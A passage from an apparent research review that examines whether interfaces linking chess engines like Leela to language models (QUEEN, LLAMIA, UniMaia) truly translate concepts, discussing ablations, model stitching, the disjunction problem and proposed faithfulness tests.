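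These accuracies show that a frozen language model can answer detailed questions about a position that it receives only as another network's activations. But none of the questions requires judging who is winning or which move is best. Every answer follows from the rules of chess and the locations of the pieces, and the engine receives those locations as input. So the training teaches the blocks to recover the board and work out what the rules imply about it, and would do so even if the engine played badly.

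Bhaskar and colleagues also added new tokens to the language model's vocabulary for the 64 squares and 12 types of piece, and trained their vectors along with the blocks. They did this partly because the model's existing vectors for words such as "bishop" and "knight" might carry meanings from outside chess. This was sensible engineering, but it makes QUEEN a poor test of convergence, because training supplied the most basic correspondence between the two networks, that of the engine's representation of a bishop to a token for a bishop.

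### What the ablations of QUEEN show

Bhaskar and colleagues measured each component's contribution by training versions of QUEEN without it. They tested these versions after a second phase of training, in which the model learned how to explain positions by training on about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6-Sol. At that point the full system had a rating of 1782, and its first move avoided a serious mistake in 73.9% of tactical puzzles.

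Without the generated questions, this figure fell to 1.3%, although the model was still connected to the engine. If a simple, easily found map already existed between the two networks, one might expect training on 8,400 explanations to partly recover it. But this was a harsh test, because the second phase trained the blocks at a tenth of the first phase's learning rate, a setting meant for blocks that already work, and full explanations are difficult material to start with.

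Replacing the engine with a written list of the pieces reduced the figure to 9.7%. This is strong evidence that the complete connection helps, but the text version also lacked the 470 million parameters of the cross-attention blocks, so the test can't separate the benefit of Leela's training from that of the added parameters.

QUEEN's eventual rating of 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster, is even less informative about translation, because most of the improvement came from seven further rounds of training that changed the language model's own weights. In each round, QUEEN explained the positions that its candidate moves led to, and a second language model merged these explanations into one for the original position. The chess engine Stockfish helped filter out merged explanations that didn't improve on QUEEN's first attempt, and QUEEN then trained on the rest.

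The choice of explanations also affected the rating. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the GPT-5.6-Sol examples with explanations generated from templates and Stockfish's evaluation features, the rating at the start of the seven rounds was 2115 instead of 1782. Both versions had the same training on questions, so the 333-point difference can't reflect how well the blocks translate the engine's activations.

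QUEEN still plays less well than Leela. Bhaskar and colleagues regard this gap as a form of verbalization debt, a term Harini and colleagues use for the loss that arises when the engine's knowledge enters the language model as text. QUEEN receives that knowledge as activations, and its loss comes instead from having to express the knowledge in language.

QUEEN could copy the move chosen by the engine, Leela, and then make up a reason for it. Bhaskar and colleagues tested for this in 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. QUEEN chose Leela's move in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%. They take the disagreement as a sign that QUEEN uses Leela's representations to make its own choice.

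The disagreement could also come from imperfect copying of the engine's preferences, which would often lead to a different move when five moves are almost equally good. A model choosing at random among five or more good moves would agree with Leela at most about 20% of the time, so 46.2% agreement suggests that the engine has considerable influence. Disagreement about moves also doesn't show that the explanations draw on the engine's reasons, and a GPT-5.6-Sol judge rated QUEEN's use of chess concepts below GPT-5.6-Sol's own.

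### How much each map had to learn

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three ways of connecting the engine, so a map's size can be considered separately from its type. The table lists them with the other interfaces.

| Interface | Trained connection | Parameters in the connection | What else training changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images to GPT-J | One linear layer | About 4.2 million for vectors of 1,024 numbers | Nothing |
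| LLAMIA | Three-layer network producing 32 vectors | Not stated | The whole language model, in the second stage |
| QUEEN | 16 cross-attention blocks | About 470 million | Vectors for new tokens, and later the language model |
| QUEEN, input version | Two-layer network producing 64 vectors | About 83 million | Small adjustments to the language model's attention weights |
| QUEEN, direct version | Linear maps into every layer of the language model | About 612 million | Not stated |

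The input version resembles LLAMIA's bridge. For each square, it joins the vectors from all the engine's layers, converts them into one vector, and places that at the start of the language model's input. On SmolLM3 it was almost as accurate as cross-attention, with 99.0% on questions about current moves and 93.2% on those about future moves. But Bhaskar and colleagues couldn't get meaningful results from it while the language model stayed frozen.

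In the image experiments, by contrast, a single linear layer into the input of a frozen model was enough for captions. Chess may be harder because a frozen language model has had little training on board positions, or because listing every attacker of a square requires more precision than writing a caption. SmolLM3 is also half the size of GPT-J. No study has varied these factors separately, so the contrast is only weak evidence that chess engines are less similar to language models than image encoders are.

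The direct version is the closest to a linear map of any interface in the two chess papers. For each position in its input, attention uses a key vector, which determines how much weight the position gets, and a value vector, which is the information passed on. After a normalisation step, this version computed keys and values for every layer of the language model as linear functions of the engine's activations. Bhaskar and colleagues dropped it because it was 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the other two versions in early tests on questions about where pieces were.

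It was also the largest of the three. The number of parameters is therefore an unreliable guide to what a map can do, since a linear map can compute only linear functions, even with hundreds of millions of weights.

The same applies to LLAMIA. Its bridge turns 1,024 numbers into 32 vectors of 5,120 numbers each, so even a single linear layer in its place would have 1,024 × 163,840, or about 168 million, weights. The bridge has three layers with nonlinear functions between them, although Harini and colleagues once call it a "linear adapter". They don't report a test with one linear layer. When they varied the number of vectors, the average score rose from 45.1 with 4 vectors to 56.9 with 32 and was no higher with 64.

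### From text to a chess engine

Siu and Istead worked in the other direction. Their system, UniMaia, uses written instructions to change how a frozen version of Leela plays, for example to match the style of a player with a certain rating or to play a particular opening. A language model already trained on chess text encodes the instruction. Each layer of the engine has a trained companion layer that uses the engine's activations and the encoded instruction to compute a correction, which is added to the activations before the next layer. The corrections start at zero, so the engine initially plays as usual.

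UniMaia learned from about 67 million moves in human games, paired with descriptions that a program filled in from each game's records. On new games with varied instructions, it predicted 55.9% of the human moves, compared with 39.2% for the unmodified engine. When the prompt named an opening and listed its usual moves, UniMaia predicted 81.6% of the moves and the unmodified engine predicted 50.4%.

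Text can therefore steer a policy network that has never processed text, but the connection again had to learn a lot. Siu and Istead began with a single cross-attention layer near the input. They got the largest improvement during development by replacing it with companion layers throughout the engine and a similar correction to the engine's output. Many of the instructions also require little understanding. A prompt that lists the moves of an opening contains the answer, and Siu and Istead acknowledge that their opening tests may partly reward memorised names. The system is also sensitive to small changes in wording, which would be surprising if it had connected the meaning of an instruction to a matching concept in the engine.

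### Two readings of the chess interfaces

On the more favourable reading, LLAMIA and QUEEN show that a language model can use what a chess engine has learned. The jump in puzzle interest from 0.08 to 0.52 is hard to explain otherwise. The language model without an engine stayed near chance on this task, as did the versions that received text or ChessCLIP's vectors, so the useful information must have come from Leela's activations. QUEEN's training on questions changed nothing in the language model except its new tokens, so the model's existing layers could process information from a network that was not trained on language.

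This practical success counts against the strongest form of the divergence view, in which a narrowly trained policy has nothing a language model could use. It is much weaker evidence that the two networks represented chess similarly beforehand, because training a flexible bridge on millions of examples can create a correspondence that didn't exist.

Suppose a program swapped the tokens for bishops and knights in every question and answer used to train QUEEN. The engine would still represent the two pieces differently, but the blocks could learn to connect each representation with the wrong token. There is little reason to expect this to be harder than learning the correct tokens, since the tokens were new. The system would then answer every question with the two tokens consistently swapped. Smith and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary stitching, where a trained layer could learn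 to classify a 7 as an 8.

Answering questions about boards may not require a trained engine either, since an untrained one would probably still preserve which piece stands on which square. Blocks with 470 million parameters might learn to recover the pieces from its activations and then work out the legal moves. They might need more training, and they would presumably help less with choosing a good move. Nobody has tried this.

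### Experiments that could separate the two readings

Neither chess paper reports a CKA or neighbour score between the engine and the language model, and neither tests an untrained engine, which would be a small change to either system. If LLAMIA's score on puzzle interest fell to about 0.08 with an untrained Leela, its gain would clearly come from what the engine learned. If QUEEN still answered nearly all its questions with an untrained Leela, its accuracy would mostly reflect what the blocks had learned.

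A linear bridge would show how much of the translation depends on computing new features. In LLAMIA, this would mean replacing the three layers with one linear layer and keeping the language model frozen, since training the language model could compensate for a poor bridge. If the linear bridge did as well as the original, the engine's knowledge would already be in a form that weighted sums can extract. That still wouldn't show that the language model had matching concepts.

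The most informative experiment would measure how success changes with the number of paired examples. Huh and colleagues predict that alignment reduces the amount of paired data a translation needs, so a trained engine should need fewer examples than an untrained one, and the correct vocabulary should be easier to learn than a swapped one. To test the vocabulary prediction, the language model would have to keep its ordinary words for the pieces, because new tokens have no earlier meaning that could help or hinder learning.

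LLAMIA used 5 million positions and QUEEN used 61 million examples, but either system might have needed far fewer. Testing this for LLAMIA would take little compute, because the first stage of training took only one or two GPU-hours with the largest language model. Harini and colleagues could repeat that stage with 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 positions. They have already connected several engines to more than one size of language model. If the engine and language model pairs with the highest similarity scores before training needed the fewest examples, that would be direct evidence that convergence makes translation easier.

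## Whether a translated concept keeps its meaning

An interface that needs few paired examples can still mislabel the signals it carries. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a chess engine's activations that seems to represent king safety and maps it into a language model, which then starts writing that White's king is exposed. To call this a translation, the researcher would have to show that the map predicts the right label, that the language model uses the mapped signal, and that the signal means the same thing in the language model as it did in the engine. Experiments with learned interfaces mostly test the first two.

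### A king-safety signal that tracks open files

In chess, an open file is a column of the board with no pawns on it. Rooks and queens attack along open files, so a king next to one is often in danger. Suppose the engine's signal is on whenever the king is next to an open file. Suppose also that a commentator has judged whether the king is in danger in two sets of 100 positions.

| Position | Signal | Ordinary games | Specially chosen positions |
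|---|---|---|---|
| Open file, king in danger | On | 45 | 25 |
| Open file, king safe | On | 5 | 25 |
| No open file, king in danger | Off | 5 | 25 |
| No open file, king safe | Off | 45 | 25 |

In ordinary games, a map that translates "on" as "the king is exposed" agrees with the commentator 90 times out of 100. The language model may also use the signal, writing about an exposed king when the researcher turns it on and dropping the remark when it is turned off. But the signal tracks open files. An open file does little harm once the rooks and queens are gone, and a king hemmed in by its own pawns can be checkmated along the back row. In the second set, where open files and danger vary independently, the map is right 50 times out of 100, no better than guessing. Testing the map on additional ordinary games wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would still be about 90% accurate and the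 errors would look like noise in the commentator's labels.

When Lomasov and colleagues moved their probes from standard chess to Chess960, which shuffles the back rank, accuracy at detecting open files and diagonals fell from 78% to 71% for one type of linear probe and from 73% to 63% for another, although an open file is the same in both games. The probes may have relied partly on arrangements of pieces that are common in standard chess. However, the network also plays Chess960 much worse, so it may represent open files less accurately there.

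### Why correlation doesn't settle what a signal means

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) connects this difficulty to the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor posed in 1987. Suppose a brain state occurs both when someone sees a dog and when they see a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, in which case it misrepresents the horse, or it might represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light", in which case it is correct both times. Even a complete record of when the state occurs would fit both interpretations.

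The engine's signal has the same ambiguity. It could be a rough indicator of danger that is wrong in 10% of ordinary positions, or a perfect indicator of open files. A faithful translation would be "the king is probably exposed" in the first case and "there is an open file next to the king" in the second.

Landau and Keren direct this objection at the Platonic representation hypothesis. Similarity scores compare how activations vary across inputs, so they don't show what any activation represents. Two networks might arrange chess positions identically because both track open files rather than danger. Landau and Keren accept that networks may develop similar useful structures, but argue that this doesn't show the networks are converging on reality itself.

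They also cite the calibration results of Gröger and colleagues as a practical case of the disjunction problem, because larger networks have more opportunities to correlate by accident. The connection is loose, because chance similarity shrinks as researchers add inputs, whereas the disjunction problem would remain even with unlimited data.

The best reply to the objection is that meaning also depends on function. According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and in animals that function comes from evolution. Neural networks did not evolve, but Landau and Keren point to a version of the theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea in which learning from feedback can also give a state its function. The state's content then depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it.

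Experiments can therefore answer part of the question. A researcher could artificially turn on the engine's signal in positions with no rooks or queens left. If the engine then starts defending its king, the signal works as a warning of danger that can be wrong. If the signal only ever leads the engine to bring rooks to the file, it works as an open-file signal.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, ran causal tests on an earlier version of Leela. They gave it a puzzle and a slightly altered copy, such as one with a piece removed. They copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered puzzle into Leela's processing of the original, and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell. To isolate subtle information, they chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's top move but hardly affected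 a weaker network's.

The most revealing square was the destination of the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Changing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Changing the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the destination of the immediate move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Leela therefore uses information about a move it hasn't yet made. A probe could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy, but this alone would have shown only that the information was present.

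These results come from 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and the weaker network didn't, so they may not hold for quieter positions. Copying a square's activations from one position to another also transfers everything that differs between the positions at that square. To learn what the activations represent, a researcher needs some pairs of positions that differ in open files but not in danger, and others that do the reverse. If the engine treats two properties alike in every position, no such test can separate them, and a faithful translation couldn't distinguish them either.

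### Moving concepts between related language models

Concepts transfer best between networks that have much in common. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between the middle or later layers of a smaller and a larger language model from the same family. They trained one map in each direction on ordinary internet text to reproduce the other model's activations, adding a penalty when the two maps failed to undo each other.

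The table gives the average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better. "Smaller into larger" means the early layers come from the smaller model and the late layers from the larger one.

| Pair of models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
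| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models. This is accurate for GPT-2, where feeding the small model into the medium one gave almost exactly the small model's own loss, but generous for Gemma. There the loss rose by 0.92, so the stitched model typically gave the correct token about 40% of the probability that the larger model gave it.

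Translating from the smaller model to the larger one and back raised the loss by less than 1% in all three pairs. This is weak evidence that concepts kept their meaning, because training rewarded the maps for undoing each other and, as with vec2vec, the return translation can reverse a mistranslation.

Averaged over eight yes-or-no classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger model's mapped activations as a probe trained directly on the larger model. This shows that a probe can still predict the labels when it is given mapped activations from another model.

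To test whether the receiving model uses a mapped direction, Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors, which are directions along which adjusting a model's activations changes its output. They found a direction for each of several European languages by subtracting the average activation for English text from the average for text in that language. They then mapped each direction to the other Gemma model and set the activations along it to their typical value for text in that language. On 163 prompts that didn't ask for a particular language, the transferred directions often made the model answer in the intended one. For individual languages, the transferred vector tended to work either about as well as the model's own or hardly at all. More common languages tended to transfer better, and steering the format of an answer worked less well than steering its language.

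Chen and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for a test that comes closer to measuring meaning. They transferred the smaller model's whole dictionary of features to the larger one. For each feature, they estimated how much it contributed to predicting each next token, and correlated these estimates before and after the transfer. Features tied to sentence structure, such as one that might respond to the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features tied to subject matter varied more, with some transferring very well and others poorly.

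One feature in GPT-2 small switched off an attention head in a later layer. In GPT-2 medium, the transferred feature still switched off a head but also activated attention, a result that Chen and colleagues call somewhat mysterious. A transferred feature can therefore keep the role that researchers test for and gain another that they didn't expect.

The transferred dictionaries were also worse than dictionaries trained from scratch on the larger model, partly because they can't cover more directions than the smaller model has. They were still a useful starting point, and for Pythia they reduced the computation needed to train a good dictionary by 30–50%.

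The maps were fitted without any information about which direction stood for French, so the successful transfers are good evidence of shared structure. But the models in each pair had the same training data, tokenizer and objective, so they had far more in common than a chess engine and a language model do. Chen and colleagues leave models from different families to future work.

### Concepts that have no name

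A language model may have no counterpart for some of a chess engine's concepts. McGrath and colleagues found that many human concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's activations. But in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that human players lack.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues compared the sequence it selected with sequences it rated lower. They looked for a vector with few non-zero entries whose dot product with the network's activations was higher throughout the selected sequence. Such a vector represents something that the selected sequence has and the others lack. For sequences that succeed by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison.

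Each concept had to pass two filters to be kept. It had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system improved faster at relevant positions after training on examples of it. It also had to be new, meaning that the vector representing it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. In two late layers, activations for AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than those for grandmasters' games, even though the raw positions spanned fewer. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human play.

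In one example, most players would capture with a rook to continue attacking the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, the only way to keep its advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

Researchers taught four leading grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero by showing them example positions with AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters then chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. With only four players and a before-and-after comparison, it is hard to tell whether they learned the particular concepts or became more willing to consider the kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to play. But the method shows how a concept could be passed on without a word for it.

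A language model is also likely to misdescribe a concept that has no word, because an affine map always produces some output, even when the receiving model has no matching concept. The map would probably place AlphaZero's regrouping plan near a familiar idea that often occurs in similar positions, such as retreat, and the model would explain that the queen is retreating. This explanation would be fluent and consistent with the move but would miss the reason for the move.

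### Correct concepts can still be too vague

Even a correct name for a concept may convey little of what the engine has computed. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, measured how much a description helps a player solve a puzzle, compared with no description. At each turn, they tried up to three replies by the opponent and continued with the one the player handled worst. Stockfish then estimated the player's chance of winning from the final position.

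The table gives average scores on 100 puzzles for two language models, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b. The keywords were accurate themes, such as "fork", that Lichess users assigned to each puzzle. Both rows with descriptions use ones written by o3.

| What the player received | o3 as player | gpt-oss-120b as player |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Concept keywords | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Description based on the keywords | 0.65 | 0.48 |
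| Description based on the engine's planned moves | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| The planned moves as structured data | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| The engine's own play, for comparison | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Keywords didn't help o3. Most of the benefit came from the engine's planned moves. A player who knows that a position contains a fork still has to find it and know what to do if the opponent avoids it. An interface that translated only an engine's concepts might therefore give players correct explanations of little use to them.

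Cui and colleagues found that o3 didn't fully follow its instructions and suggested concrete moves from its own knowledge of chess, which explains the weaker player's jump from 0.32 to 0.48. These suggestions were useful but didn't come from the keywords, so an explanation's usefulness can't establish that it is faithful to its source.

Cui and colleagues also tested 30 students on puzzles from a chess manual. The students averaged 0.44 without a description, 0.51 with one by o3 and 0.53 with the manual's. When o3 played the puzzles, its own descriptions helped it more than the manual's did. The students also did better with o3's descriptions when the opponent played only the expected replies, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.57. The differences between the two kinds of description are small relative to the variation among players, but they are a reason not to rely on language models alone to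 judge explanations meant for people.

### QUEEN's explanations

Bhaskar and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to judge QUEEN's explanations. QUEEN connects the chess engine Leela to a language model by cross-attention. GPT-5.6-Sol scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they covered the relevant lines of play, how well they used chess concepts, and how fluent they were.

| Model | Playing strength | Lines of play | Concepts | Fluency |
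|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | 514 (lost every game) | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

QUEEN was by far the strongest player, but it scored lower on concepts than GPT-5.6-Luna, which is almost 900 rating points weaker. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to hallucinated patterns. The Stockfish filter compared only the recommended moves, not the reasons for them, so an invented fork or pin could remain in the merged explanations from one round of training and become training data for the next.

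Leela's activations clearly help QUEEN choose moves, but QUEEN seems to use them without keeping their meaning. It might instead translate Leela's concepts accurately at first and lose them in the later rounds. The judge is also imperfect, since it scored its own explanations alongside QUEEN's. Because it plays much worse than QUEEN, it might also mistake a correct but unfamiliar idea for a hallucination. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an explanation was faithful, because the judge assesses the text, not whether the stated reasons match those in Leela's activations.

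### Tests that would separate translation from invention

The most direct test is to change the engine's activations and check whether the explanation changes to match. A researcher could take two positions that differ by one pawn, with White's king exposed in one and safe in the other. The researcher would then copy the relevant activations from the exposed position into the engine's processing of the safe one, following the method of Jenner and colleagues, and leave any written description of the board unchanged. If the interface translates king safety, the explanation should switch from "safe" to "exposed" while its remarks about material stay the same. The engine's move probabilities should also change, for example by shifting toward defensive moves.

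Comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the engine's play would expose the false king-safety signal. Copying activations from a similar position with an open file into a position without rooks or queens would make the language model write that the king is exposed, but the engine would do no more to protect its king than before. If the engine's moves changed but the explanation didn't, the explanation would probably be fabricated.

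A researcher could also withhold whole concepts from training. Suppose the training data for an interface contained no questions or explanations about knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is safe from enemy pawns. If the language model still identified outposts from the engine's activations, the interface would be using a correspondence it hadn't been taught. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps without concept labels, so their transfers pass a test of this kind. The chess test would need positions that distinguish outposts from concepts that remained in training, such as advanced knights. Otherwise, the model could succeed by relying on those concepts.

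The language model also needs to be tested with only a written description of the board, since it may be able to work out from the description that a king is exposed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports a related comparison for methods in which one language model describes another's activations. The study reconstructed the input text from the activations and had a language model answer from that text alone. This matched the original results on half of the tasks used to test Patchscopes, one such method, and the input text partly explained the results on the other half.

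Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version of QUEEN that received only the board as text, but they used it to compare playing strength. A comparison of explanations should have both versions explain the same move, so that differences in playing strength don't affect the result. It should include positions where the obvious reason for the move is wrong, as with AlphaZero's queen move to c1. If the version without the engine gave the correct reason equally often, the engine's activations would have added nothing to the explanation.

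If a concept has no name, the researcher could give the language model a new token for it and train the token on examples, much as Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters. The researcher could then test whether the model and the engine apply the concept to the same new positions, including those where the nearest familiar concept would give a different answer.
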